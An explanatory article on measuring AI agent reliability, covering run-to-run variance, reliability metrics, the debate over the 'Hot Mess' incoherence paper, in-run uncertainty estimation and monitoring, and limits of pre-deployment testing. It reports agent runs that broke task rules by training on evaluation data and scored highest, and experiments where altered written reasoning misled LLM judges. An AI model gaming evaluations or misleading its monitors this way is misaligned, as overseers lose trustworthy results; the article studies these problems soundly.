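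Researchers tested six pairings of a model with a harness, the software that runs the loop around the model, and ran each pairing 52 times. The average scores of the six pairings differed by at most 0.0095, which was less than the typical standard deviation among runs of the same pairing, 0.0107. When they compared two harnesses on the same model using three runs of each, the weaker harness came out ahead 28 to 44% of the time.

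They also tried replacing GLM-5.3 Flash with a larger model, GLM-5.3. The table shows how many runs of each option it would take to detect the differences they observed.

| Comparison | Difference in AUROC | Runs of each needed |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model against smaller | 0.0091 | 21 |
| Best harness against worst, GLM-5.3 | 0.0067 | 39 |
| Best harness against worst, GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.0039 | 113 |

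The larger model was clearly better on average, but in comparisons of one run from each, the smaller model still won 28% of the time. Some questions can be answered with far less data. For example, a few runs would have been enough to establish that the agents helped, because every run in the main experiment that followed the task's rules improved on the original program.

Variation can be useful to someone who runs an agent several times and keeps the best result. The best of three rule-abiding attempts typically scored 0.0081 higher than a single attempt, almost as much as the larger model gained. But 10 of the 312 runs in the main experiment broke the task's data rules, for instance by training on data meant only for evaluation, and these included the seven highest scores. Someone choosing by score alone would probably have picked a run that broke the rules. Much of the gain also failed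 to carry over to flights from the following year, on which the programs kept only a third of their improvement and the spread between runs halved.

### Reliability as something separate from accuracy

The most thorough attempt to measure these differences is *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), from Princeton University. The paper bases twelve metrics on four ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures are dangerous.

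| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs all succeed or all fail |
| | Action mix | Whether runs use the same kinds of action |
| | Action order | Whether runs take those actions in the same order |
| | Resources | How much cost, time and tool use vary |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, relative to normal |
| | Environment | Accuracy when formats and names change, relative to normal |
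| | Prompt | Accuracy on reworded instructions, relative to normal |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate |
| | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher on successes (AUROC) |
| | Brier score | The squared gap between confidence and result |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks without a rule violation |
| | Harm | How severe the violations are |

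Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 questions from GAIA, the test for general assistants, and 26 tasks from Yao and colleagues' airline test. They left out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them. Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature 0 where the model allowed it. In separate runs, the researchers reworded the instructions, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, or changed details such as date formats. They asked the agents to rate their confidence after each task, and a language model judged rule violations.

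To separate reliability from accuracy, they compare each agent with itself. If $\hat p$ is the share of the five runs in which an agent solves a task, its outcome consistency on that task is

$$(2\hat p-1)^2.$$

An agent that always fails and one that always succeeds both score 1 for consistency. With many runs, an agent that has an 80% chance of solving each task would score 0.36, while one that always solves the same 80% of tasks would score 1. The robustness score works similarly, dividing an agent's accuracy under difficult conditions by its normal accuracy. The harm score includes only tasks with a violation, so it doesn't depend on how often violations occur.

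The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Safety is kept separate because an average could hide a rare catastrophe. Rabanser and colleagues found that models released over 24 months improved substantially in accuracy but only slightly in reliability. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA.

The individual metrics changed in very different ways. Calibration improved and rule violations became less common, although wrong charges and refunds remained the most frequent violation. Agents usually chose similar kinds of action from run to run but varied their order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a more capable model knows more ways to approach a task. Nearly all agents coped well with failing tools, but many did worse when someone merely reworded the request. The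 tool failures in this test were explicit, such as timeouts, and Kraishan found that agents notice these more often than wrong values.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* shows that the newest models in the study (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7) were all noticeably more accurate than earlier models. Their reliability rose a little on the airline tasks, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors on GAIA. The tracker does not yet cover Claude Opus 4.8 or later models.

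The tracker also describes a correction to the first version of the study, in which the formula for outcome consistency gave a score of zero to every task with mixed results. An agent that succeeded four times out of five should have scored 0.36, and one that succeeded three times should have scored 0.04, but both scored zero. Four readers independently noticed the mistake. The researchers also blocked several ways agents could find GAIA's answers, including online copies of the test.

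The tracker's scores suggest that reliability is not measured entirely separately from accuracy. The lowest-ranked agent has an accuracy of 16.7% and a reliability of 0.69, while the top-ranked one has an accuracy of 74.6% and a reliability of 0.87. About three quarters of the gain in reliability comes from predictability, which rises from 0.43 to 0.84. The overall score measures predictability only by the Brier score, which depends on accuracy and equals the success rate for an agent that always claims to be certain. Consistency rises only from 0.72 to 0.82, so the central finding still holds, and it would look stronger without the Brier score. But robustness had almost no room to improve, as even the lowest-ranked agent scored 0.92, and this makes the overall trend look flatter.

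Rabanser and colleagues answer two objections. The first is that a sufficiently accurate agent would also be reliable, making the extra metrics redundant. They agree that this holds for perfect accuracy, but argue that agents are far from it, and that two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. In their essay *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that unpredictable failures would stop mattering in high-stakes autonomous work only at an accuracy of 99.9 to 99.999%. The second objection is that consistency isn't always desirable, since a brainstorming tool that always gave the same ideas would be useless. They reply that users can leave out any metric that doesn't suit their purpose.

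According to the essay, reliability could also be improving quickly even if it is improving more slowly than accuracy. If the trend continued in a straight line, agents would reach full reliability in three years. Rabanser and colleagues don't expect this, because they think each tenfold reduction in unreliability will be about as hard as the one before. They also acknowledge that their choice of metrics is partly subjective, though they made it before running any experiments.

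The experiments used only one harness per benchmark, and 26 airline tasks are few for measuring small improvements. Rabanser and colleagues also warn that running agents at temperature 0 could make them look more reliable than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy.

### Systematic and random errors

An agent that books the wrong date every time has a different problem from one that books a different wrong date in each run. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked which kind of failure will dominate as models become more capable. They wanted to know whether advanced AI is more likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently or to act in ways that serve no goal at all. They split a model's error into two parts:

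$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance},\qquad \text{incoherence}=\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}.$$

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results differ between runs. An incoherence of 0 means the model makes the same errors every time, while a value near 1 means almost all of its error is random.

For programming tasks, the researchers checked which automated tests each attempt passed. If an agent passes a given test with probability $p$, its error is $1-p$, its squared bias is $(1-p)^2$, and its variance is $p(1-p)$. Its incoherence is the variance divided by the error, which equals $p$. If each task had one such test, the agent with an 80% chance on every task would have an incoherence of 0.8, compared with 0 for the agent that always solves the same 80% of tasks.

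Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, generally sampling each question at least 30 times. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, SWE-bench and questions about AI safety. In every setting, incoherence was higher on questions where the models reasoned longer or took more actions.

Harder questions need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with more reasoning than the median were much more incoherent than shorter ones, though both were about equally accurate. Setting the models to reason for longer slightly reduced incoherence, except in Sonnet 4.

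The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were less incoherent on easy questions but slightly more incoherent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a mathematical function. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance. Averaging several answers to a question also reduced variance, as expected, but averaging is of little use when actions are irreversible, such as the booking agent's payments.

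Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper concluded that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. The reaction on AI safety forums was critical. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objected that the paper's "incoherence" has little to do with the word's ordinary meaning. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost completely incoherent, even though it hardly ever goes wrong. The formula for programming tasks has the same problem. If an agent improves from 50% to 90% on every test, it makes a fifth as many errors, but its incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

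Sohl-Dickstein, the paper's senior author, replied that the measure describes the kind of errors that remain rather than their number. In his view, RobertM's hypothetical model would still be better than one with consistent errors, because any wrong goal it pursued would be unlikely to stay the same across runs. He made an exception for goals that developers train into a model by mistake. The researchers accepted part of the criticism, changing the term to "error-incoherence" and toning down a blog post that Sohl-Dickstein admitted was partly sloppy.

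RobertM also accused the paper of selective emphasis in its results on model size, since larger Gemma3 models were less incoherent on four of five groups of questions. Sohl-Dickstein answered that two of the three main comparisons found more incoherence in more intelligent systems. But one of those was a survey of people's opinions and the other was the experiment with small imitation models, so neither is much evidence about ordinary language models. Sohl-Dickstein and RobertM agree that the results for size are mixed.

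The finding that longer attempts vary more is stronger, but its cause is disputed. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* (2026) suggests that the questions, rather than the models, may explain it. A short argument might plausibly support only one or two of the possible answers, while a long one could support any of them. Longer attempts would then vary more regardless of the model. A run may also become long because something has already gone wrong.

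Most error can still be systematic even when the random share is rising. In METR's repeated runs, GPT-5 had mixed results on only about a third of the tasks near its time horizon, and it never solved another third. If it solved the mixed tasks half of the time, about a sixth of its error would be random by this measure.

A third post, *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* (2026), argues that errors that look random can have different causes. A booking agent might lose track of a condition the customer mentioned early on, fail to ask about something it needed to know, or consider all the facts and still make a bad choice. To tell these apart, the post proposes repeating the early information just before the decision, then giving the agent an explicit chance to ask for more, and counting the failures each change prevents. It predicts that lost information causes most of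 the incoherence in long runs, but reports no results.

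## Estimating during a run whether it will succeed

When an airline's agent is booking a flight, the airline needs to know how likely that run is to end with the right ticket, ideally before the agent charges the card. It can't repeat each customer's booking ten times to measure the success rate, so it has to estimate from the one run in progress. Most attempts to do this start from confidence signals that researchers developed for single answers.

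### Three confidence signals

Software can use a model's token probabilities to measure how unsure the model was, with almost no extra computation. But most leading models don't consistently provide these probabilities, as Oh and colleagues point out. The probabilities also reflect wording as much as meaning. An agent may be almost certain to ask for the travel date, yet split its probability between "Which day?" and "When would you like to fly?" Over thousands of tokens, uncertainty about harmless choices like this can obscure uncertainty about the few that matter.

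Developers with full access to a model can instead train a small classifier to read the model's internal activations at every step. Among the papers they reviewed, Lin and colleagues found no test of whether a classifier trained on factual questions can also recognise wrong actions in a long run.

Another signal is how often the replies match when the software samples the same step several times. The software usually groups replies that mean the same thing before comparing them. Grouping actions is harder than grouping sentences, because different database queries can return the same flights, and repeating a query can return different ones. Sampling also takes more computation, since ten samples at each step of the ten-step booking require 100 replies instead of 10. Repeating the whole run ten times requires about as many replies and, outside a simulation, would buy a ticket each time.

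The software can also ask the model how confident it is. This works with any model and adds about one line per step. But models tend to give high, round numbers, and no theory connects those numbers to the chance of being right. Oh and colleagues argue that stated confidence becomes more inflated as the log grows and fills with noisy results.

The table gives the AUROC on τ²-bench for two token-based measures and for the agent's stated confidence, each averaged over the run. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

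| Model and tasks | Success rate | Token surprise | Token entropy | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, retail | 50.9% | 0.597 | 0.580 | 0.575 |
| GPT-4.1, phone support | 51.7% | 0.624 | 0.611 | 0.685 |
| Kimi-K2.5, retail | 44.7% | 0.469 | 0.468 | 0.523 |
| Kimi-K2.5, phone support | 96.5% | 0.645 | 0.664 | 0.580 |

Even at the best score, 0.685, stated confidence would rank a failed run above a successful one almost a third of the time. Stated confidence had a statistically significant correlation with success only for GPT-4.1 on the phone-support tasks. Kimi-K2.5 failed too few phone tasks for its scores there to be very informative.

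In *From Sequence to Structure*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested six open-weight models on τ²-bench, command-line tasks and GAIA. Averaged over the three tests, token entropy distinguished successful runs from failed ones no better than chance for GPT-oss-120B (AUROC 0.492), but fairly well for Gemma 4 31B (0.806).

Their results for Qwen3.5-27B are hard to interpret. In a preliminary test on the airline tasks, the probability of the model's output had an AUROC of 0.205. A random signal would score 0.5, and reversing this one would give 0.795, yet they describe the result as close to random. Their main results give 0.547 for the same model and signal on τ²-bench, and they don't explain the difference.

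### From confidence in a step to confidence in a run

An agent's confidence is calibrated if, among the steps to which it assigns a 90% chance of success, 90% succeed. An agent can be calibrated in this sense and still give the wrong probability for the whole run, because multiplying its step probabilities ignores any correlation between steps. In the earlier example of mixed easy and hard tasks, an agent that assigned 99% to every step would be calibrated on individual steps, but multiplying those probabilities would underestimate how many runs succeed.

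Overconfidence has the opposite effect and makes the product too high. An agent that claims a 99% chance of success at each step but achieves 97% will predict a 90% chance of success for a ten-step run, but only 74% of such runs will succeed. In Lin and colleagues' test with four unrelated questions, the average calibration error was 16 to 20 percentage points for single questions and 36 to 53 points for the product.

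The mismatch would disappear if a step counted as correct only when the run could still succeed afterwards, because a run would then succeed exactly when all its steps were correct. But nobody can observe during a run whether success is still possible, so the difficulty would lie in judging each step instead of the whole run.

### Methods that use the history of the run

One improvement is to give more weight to the steps that matter most. SAUP (Situation Awareness Uncertainty Propagation), which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2025, takes an uncertainty score $u_t$ from each step and combines them as

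$$U=\sum_t w_t\,u_t,$$

where the weight $w_t$ depends on the agent's situation at that step. Suppose nine steps of a booking have an uncertainty of 0.1 and one has 0.6. The plain average is 0.15, whether the uncertain step is the opening question or the choice of date. With a weight of 0.2 on the opening question, 3 on the date and 1 on the other eight steps, the score is 1.22 if the agent was unsure about its opening question and 2.62 if it was unsure about the date.

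SAUP learns its weights with a hidden Markov model, which infers an unobserved condition from a sequence of observations. According to *UProp* (Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2025), learning them this way requires examples with known outcomes from the same kind of task.

Their own method, UProp, separates uncertainty about the current decision from uncertainty inherited from earlier ones. Suppose a customer asks to fly on "the fifth", and the agent is equally likely to settle on May or June. Once it has settled on June, it is certain to search for 5 June, so a measure of that step alone finds no uncertainty. Seen from the start of the run, however, the search is a coin toss between two dates. If $x$ is the task and $y_t$ the decision at step $t$, then

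$$H(y_t\mid x)=H(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},x)+\sum_{i=1}^{t-1}I(y_t;y_i\mid y_{i+1},\dots,y_{t-1},x).$$

The first term on the right is the uncertainty that remains once the earlier decisions are known, which is zero bits here. The sum is the inherited part, which is one bit.

Calculating the inherited part exactly would mean exploring every path the agent could have taken. Duan and colleagues instead make ten runs. At each step they sample ten decisions, carry out one at random and keep the others for comparison. They then estimate how much uncertainty an earlier step $i$ passes on from how closely its $N$ sampled decisions resemble the one the agent carried out, $y_i^{*}$:

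$$-\log\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(\frac{e^{-d(y_i^{(n)},\,y_i^{*})^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\right)^{N}.$$

$d$ measures how much two decisions differ as strings of text. The more the alternatives differ from the chosen decision, the higher the estimate. The final estimate is the sum of both parts over all the steps, adjusted for the length of the run and averaged over the ten runs.

The sum that Duan and colleagues present as the total uncertainty of the run counts an early choice again whenever a later step depends on it. In the example, the month adds one bit when the agent chooses it and another when the agent searches, although only the month was undecided. The published approximation also gives about 6.9 instead of zero when all ten decisions are identical, and the number of such terms grows with every step. This may partly explain why they found that inherited uncertainty dominated after the first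 few steps.

UProp can still be useful as a risk score. On tasks in a Linux operating system, its average AUROC across five models was 0.771, compared with 0.748 for the best single-answer method averaged over the same samples. On questions that required several searches, it scored 0.628 against 0.593. It was not the best method for every model. Leaving out the inherited part lowered the AUROC on the Linux tasks by 4.4 to 6.7 points.

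UProp needs 1,000 model replies for a ten-step booking. It also assumes that the agent's decisions fully determine what the agent observes, so UProp leaves out seats that sell during the run and customers who change their minds.

RUPA, the method that Ma and colleagues propose, needs only one run. It represents the run as a graph in which each message, action or tool result is a point, and links connect a step to the earlier events it may depend on. Some links mark repetition, for instance, and others mark a response to an error message. The risk at step $t$ is

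$$R_t=U_t+0.7\,G_t+0.3\,m_t,$$

where $U_t$ is the uncertainty of the step itself, $G_t$ is a weighted average of the risk at linked events, and $m_t$ is a fading average of all earlier risk. Links that mark repetition get the most weight, and all links lose 20% of their weight with each step of distance. They compared RUPA with SAUP and UProp on their three tests. The table shows the average AUROC.

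| Model | Token entropy | SAUP | UProp | RUPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.559 | 0.595 | 0.588 | 0.656 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.579 | 0.608 | 0.595 | 0.645 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.711 | 0.761 | 0.721 | 0.780 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.806 | 0.842 | 0.836 | 0.861 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 0.492 | 0.520 | 0.567 | 0.577 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.666 | 0.670 | 0.669 | 0.718 |

All three methods beat token entropy, but the choice of model matters much more than the choice of method. Token entropy on Gemma 4 31B outperforms RUPA on every other model. On τ²-bench, RUPA scored lower than UProp for two models, including GPT-oss-120B (0.577 versus 0.716). RUPA's graph does seem to help, because replacing its links with random ones lowered MiniMax-M2.7's average from 0.718 to 0.681.

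Holistic Trajectory Calibration, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2026, describes each run by features $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_m$, which range from the overall course of the run to its stability at individual steps. A simple model $g$, fitted to completed runs with known outcomes, turns these features into a probability of success, $\hat R=g(\phi_1,\dots,\phi_m)$. Lin and colleagues report that its developers tested it on eight benchmarks, with several models and types of agent, and found that it was well calibrated and separated successes from failures. Lin and colleagues did not rerun it, because its features and fitting procedure were specific to those benchmarks. An airline that wanted to use it to stop a payment would have to calculate the features from the unfinished run.

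When several agents work together, PropUQ-MAS tracks uncertainty from one to the next with the formula given earlier for errors that pass between agents. It takes each agent's own uncertainty from token probabilities or stated confidence, and asks each agent how far it accepted the messages it received. In one example from Liu and colleagues, three agents solved a maths problem and a fourth summarised their answers. The three had uncertainties of 0.20, 0.30 and 0.05, and the summariser accepted their answers with weights of 0.90, 0.90 and 0.30. The summariser's own uncertainty was only 0.10, but the combined figure was

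$$1-0.90\times0.82\times0.73\times0.985=0.469.$$

The warning was justified, since the summariser had followed two agents that were wrong and discounted the one that was right.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on maths, medical and programming questions, usually with four agents. For final answers, its AUROC was a median of 7.3% higher than that of each agent's own uncertainty, a gain of about 0.04 from a starting score of 0.60. They also measured how much accuracy improves when users reject the most uncertain answers first, and this score rose by a median of 41%. The second percentage is larger partly because some of the starting scores were close to zero.

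The acceptance weights that agents reported helped predict whether they would repeat an error. Agents that received a wrong message repeated the error 5% of the time when they reported very low acceptance and 97% of the time when they reported very high acceptance. But treating every message as fully accepted usually lowered AUROC by less than one point, so most of the gain came from passing uncertainty along, with or without the weights. The questions had fixed answers, and the method has not yet been tested in an environment that changes during the run.

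### Checking forecasts at every step

To find out how good an agent's forecasts are during a run, Lin and colleagues asked agents after every step how likely they were to succeed in the end. They then sorted the forecasts into ten groups by stated probability. If group $m$ contains $n_m$ of the $n$ forecasts, with an average forecast of $f_m$ and a success rate of $s_m$, the trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error is

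$$\text{TC-ECE}=\sum_m\frac{n_m}{n}\,|s_m-f_m|.$$

Qwen2.5-32B and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 300 questions that required facts from several articles, with at most six steps per question. Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B did household chores in ALFWorld, with at most 50 steps per chore. Lin and colleagues also fitted a baseline that predicted success from the current step number alone.

| Model and task | TC-ECE, stated forecast | TC-ECE, step number | AUROC, stated forecast | AUROC, step number |
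|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, questions | 0.125 | 0.046 | 0.591 | 0.562 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, chores | 0.209 | 0.021 | 0.533 | 0.755 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, chores | 0.650 | 0.009 | 0.293 | 0.768 |

On the chores, the step number was better on both measures, and Llama's forecasts were usually higher in runs that failed. The differences for Qwen2.5-32B were too small to be statistically reliable. Gemini's forecasts ranked runs better than the step number did but were much worse calibrated, with a TC-ECE of 0.248. Only Gemini was close to a leading model in ability, and Lin and colleagues tested it only on the short task.

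The step number predicts success well on chores because successful runs end early, while failing ones tend to continue towards the limit. On the easiest type of chore, Qwen3.5-9B averaged 16 steps and succeeded 97% of the time. On the hardest, it averaged 46 steps and succeeded 14% of the time. An evaluator should not use a run's total length as a predictor, though. In the question task, 77% of Qwen2.5-32B's three-step runs succeeded, compared with 13% of its six-step runs, but nobody knows at the second step how long the run will be.

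All four models were overconfident late in their runs. The table shows how many percentage points the average forecast was above or below the actual success rate. It compares the first step with the sixth for Qwen2.5-32B, and the first ten steps with the last ten for the two models doing chores.

| Model | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | −17 | +32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +25 | +61 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | −12 | +42 |
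| Llama-3.1-8B | +30 | +83 |

Gemini's late figure comes from only 13 forecasts. Most runs that last to step 45 fail, so agents could be overconfident by then just by repeating their first forecast, without becoming more confident as they went on.

A single score for the whole run can hide this drift. Suppose an agent makes 100 early forecasts and 100 late ones, each giving a 60% chance of success. If success follows 80 of the early forecasts and 40 of the late ones, the overall success rate is 60% and the TC-ECE is zero. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the error separately for each stage of the run, along with whether the forecasts were too high or too low.

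Adjusting the forecasts to match past results doesn't necessarily help either. For Qwen2.5-32B, the adjustment cut the TC-ECE from 0.125 to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged. For Llama, it brought the TC-ECE below 0.001 by replacing nearly every forecast with the average success rate of 11%, so the forecasts were almost perfectly calibrated but gave no indication of which runs would fail.

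An agent's confidence in its next step does not indicate how far off its forecast for the whole run is. On chores, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence in each of the last ten steps was on average 31 points too low, but its forecast for the run was 42 points too high.

### Deciding when to stop or ask

Even a perfect estimate of the risk would not tell the agent what to do about it. Lin and colleagues adopt a rule from Zhang and colleagues (2026), who compare the expected result of intervening with that of carrying on:

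$$A_i(h_t)=\mathbb{E}[U\mid\text{do }i,\,h_t]-\mathbb{E}[U\mid\text{continue},\,h_t].$$

Here $h_t$ is the run so far, $i$ is an intervention such as asking the customer, and $U$ is the value of the outcome after all costs. The agent should intervene if this gain is positive, and choose the intervention with the largest gain.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the booking agent has the wrong date. Asking the customer takes $5 worth of time and always reveals whether the date is wrong. The agent first places a free hold on a seat, which costs $2 to release if the date is wrong, and later buys a nonrefundable $400 ticket.

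| When the agent asks | Risk of a wrong date | Loss avoided if the date is wrong | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the hold | 10% | $2 | −$4.80 |
| Before the purchase | 10% | $400 | +$35 |
| After the purchase | 10% | $0 | −$5 |

The risk is the same each time, but asking is worthwhile only before the purchase. The agent can skip the question before the hold because it can still ask before the purchase. An agent that asks whenever the risk exceeds 5% would ask at all three points, and one with a 15% limit would never ask. Fixed limits are the best policy in a simpler problem that the computer scientist C. K. Chow analysed in 1970. In that problem, the system either answers or declines, declining carries a fixed penalty, and all wrong answers are equally bad.

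The agent could also hand the booking to a clerk. If the clerk costs $12 and gets 4% of such dates wrong, handing over before the purchase gains $0.06\times\$400-\$12=\$12$, which is less than asking gains. If the customer's request is so vague that the clerk would also be wrong 10% of the time, handing over loses $12. The agent should therefore hand over when the clerk is likely to do enough better to justify the fee, which may not be when the agent is least certain.

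An intervention also has to come in time. In Lin and colleagues' runs on household tasks, the first error came on average 35% of the way through for Qwen3.5-9B and 20% for Llama. Both models were about 85% confident in the action that caused it. When the first error came early, only 3% of Qwen's runs and 6% of Llama's succeeded. A monitor that waited for confidence to drop would probably have missed many of these errors.

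The gain from asking is harder to estimate than the risk of failure, because researchers can see what happens after the agent asks or after it carries on, but not both in the same run. A monitor that stops risky runs also prevents researchers from seeing whether those runs would have failed. They can find out by testing the monitor without letting it intervene, but that test doesn't measure how much intervening helps.

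Ma and colleagues tested an intervention in which agents proposed several actions at each step and carried out the one with the lowest estimated risk. On command-line tasks, this raised Qwen3.5-27B's success rate from 10.5% when actions were chosen at random to 21.3%. GPT-oss-120B improved from 7.9% to 20.2%, although RUPA's AUROC for that model on those tasks was 0.500. A score can evidently help an agent choose between actions within a task even if it can't be used to predict which runs will fail.

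### Guarantees when steps depend on history

Conformal prediction turns a confidence score into a statistical guarantee. The system scores the correct answer in each of a set of past cases and finds a threshold that, say, 95% of those scores reach. In a new case, it keeps every option that reaches the threshold. These options will include the right one at least 95% of the time, provided the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. *KnowNo*, a robot planner that Lin and colleagues describe, acts if one option remains and asks for help if several do. If both 5 May and 5 June remained, a booking agent could likewise ask the customer which date they meant.

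The guarantee is an average over cases. If the options always include the right answer for 90% of customers but only half the time for the other 10%, the average is still 95%.

The steps of a run are not exchangeable, because what the agent does at the third step affects the situation it faces at the tenth. An agent that misreads a date may then face a situation that rarely occurred in the past cases. Asking for help also changes the later steps. Statisticians have extended the method to some kinds of changing data, but according to Lin and colleagues, the standard versions don't cover steps that depend on the full history.

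Even if the guarantee held at every step, it would be weak for the run as a whole. With a 5% chance of missing the right option at each step, the chance of at least one miss could be as high as 50% over ten steps and 100% over twenty. Calibrating all the stages of a system together can give a single guarantee for the whole system, and Lin and colleagues cite one such method. But that guarantee still requires future runs to resemble past ones, so an update to the model or the website could invalidate it.

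Repeated checks also make false alarms more likely. If a monitor wrongly flags a healthy run 5% of the time at each step, and the checks are independent, it will flag about 40% of healthy ten-step runs at least once. A statistical tool called an e-process can limit these errors. It is a score, updated during the run, whose expected value for a healthy run is at most 1 no matter when the monitor stops. If the monitor raises an alarm only when the score reaches 20, it will flag at most 5% of healthy runs, however many times it checks. To build an e-process for an agent, researchers would need a model of how healthy runs behave when each action affects the evidence that follows. Lin and colleagues regard this as an open problem.

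## What testing before deployment can show

A monitor can help only after a run has started, but an airline wants to know how often an agent will make a serious mistake, such as charging the wrong customer, before letting it take bookings. The airline can run the agent many times and count the failures, but if failures are rare, this takes far more runs than most people expect. The data can't settle the dispute over 99% horizons for the same reason.

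### How many clean runs it takes

Suppose each run fails with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that $n$ runs are all clean is then $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

After 300 runs without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence takes about 30,000 runs without a failure, or about 47,000 runs in total if one fails.

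Even a good agent will often fail such a test. If its true failure rate is 1 in 20,000, half the permitted rate, it has a 22% chance of completing 30,000 runs without a failure. To have a 95% chance, it would need a true rate of about 1 in 585,000.

In 1993, the software-reliability researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini showed how little testing can establish about safety-critical software. If a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, and the tester knows nothing else about it, it has only about an even chance of surviving another 1,000 hours. Some aircraft systems must fail less than once in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that testing could not show that a system meets this requirement, since a billion hours of testing would take more than 100,000 years.

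Few people would ask that much of a booking agent. But tests of agents usually establish less than their number of runs suggests, and long runs are expensive. At $100 per run, 30,000 runs would cost $3 million, so researchers make far fewer. The business simulations described earlier used three to five runs per model, and five runs without a failure leave an upper bound of 45% on the failure rate.

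An agent's behaviour late in a run gets even less testing. If only 100 of 1,000 runs reach step 200, the tester has 100 observations of what the agent does after that. If none of them shows a late failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the late failure rate is about 3%, rather than the 0.3% that 1,000 observations would give. Those 100 runs may also be unusual, since the easy tasks have often ended by then.

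Runs on the same task are not independent either. If a tester makes $m$ runs on each task and the results on one task have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ runs are worth roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. The formula describes the precision of an average, so it is only a guide for clean records. With ten runs on each of 100 tasks and a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 runs are worth about 180, and the upper bound rises from 0.3% to 1.6%. If every run on a task ends the same way, they are worth 100. Most of METR's repeated runs did end the same way, so a new task usually tells the tester more than another attempt at an old one.

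The bound also covers only detected failures. A checker that looks only at the airline's database would miss a misquoted fare. If the checker catches half of all failures, the tester needs 60,000 clean runs instead of 30,000.

### What conventional tests assume

All these calculations assume that the tested runs resemble the later ones. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) examined that assumption for agents that help commanders plan and direct operations. They extracted 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mainly from US, UK and NATO bodies, and identified eight assumptions these practices make about the system under test. They argue that agents weaken all eight. They rely mostly on reasoning about how agents work, and classified programmes may already have better testing practices than the public documents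 suggest.

Testers can't try every input, so they sort inputs into classes that should produce the same behaviour and test a few from each. They must be able to specify that behaviour in advance. Richard and colleagues imagine an agent that reassigns military units. One proposal moves a maintenance unit between support areas. Another moves the unit that screens the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. A tester who sorted proposals by type would put both in one class and might test only the harmless one. The same problem arises with the booking agent if changing the date is free on one ticket but forfeits $400 on another.

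Developers of self-driving cars reduce the range of conditions that tests must cover by specifying the roads, weather and speeds in which a car may operate. They then draw test scenarios from that range. An airline could similarly restrict its booking agent to domestic trips for one passenger. Battlefield conditions are harder to specify in advance, and an enemy has a strong incentive to create conditions outside the specified range. Developers can also enforce some rules in ordinary software, so that they hold whatever the model does. For example, the software can block any charge without a recorded confirmation, but no such rule can check that the agent booked the trip the customer wanted.

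An agent also chooses many of its own inputs. Suppose testers switch off a ship's radar to see how an agent performs without it, and the agent starts querying other sensors. Its results depend on both the missing radar and its choice of replacements. If the software logs where every input came from, testers can partly separate the two effects.

Testers have to judge an agent's whole run to catch reckless steps that happen to end well, and they often use another language model as the judge. These judges are easy to mislead. Richard and colleagues cite experiments in which changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised the judge's false-positive rate by up to 90%.

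Conventional tests also rely on behaviour being repeatable, but two military staffs could give a planning agent the same problem and receive different plans, even if neither staff made a mistake. Testers can run the agent many times from the same starting state, measure the normal range of variation, and look for changes that fall outside it. They need to do this separately for each task because average scores can hide the variation.

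Updates make testing harder because, strictly, 30,000 clean runs support a claim about only one version of an agent. A developer who releases a version every month would need 360,000 clean runs a year, unless there is a good argument that a change can't affect the failure in question. Agents with memory can also change without a new version to prompt another test. In another of Richard and colleagues' scenarios, an agent maintains a picture of ships at sea, and each officer who comes on watch inherits the agent's guesses along with its observations and can't tell which are which.

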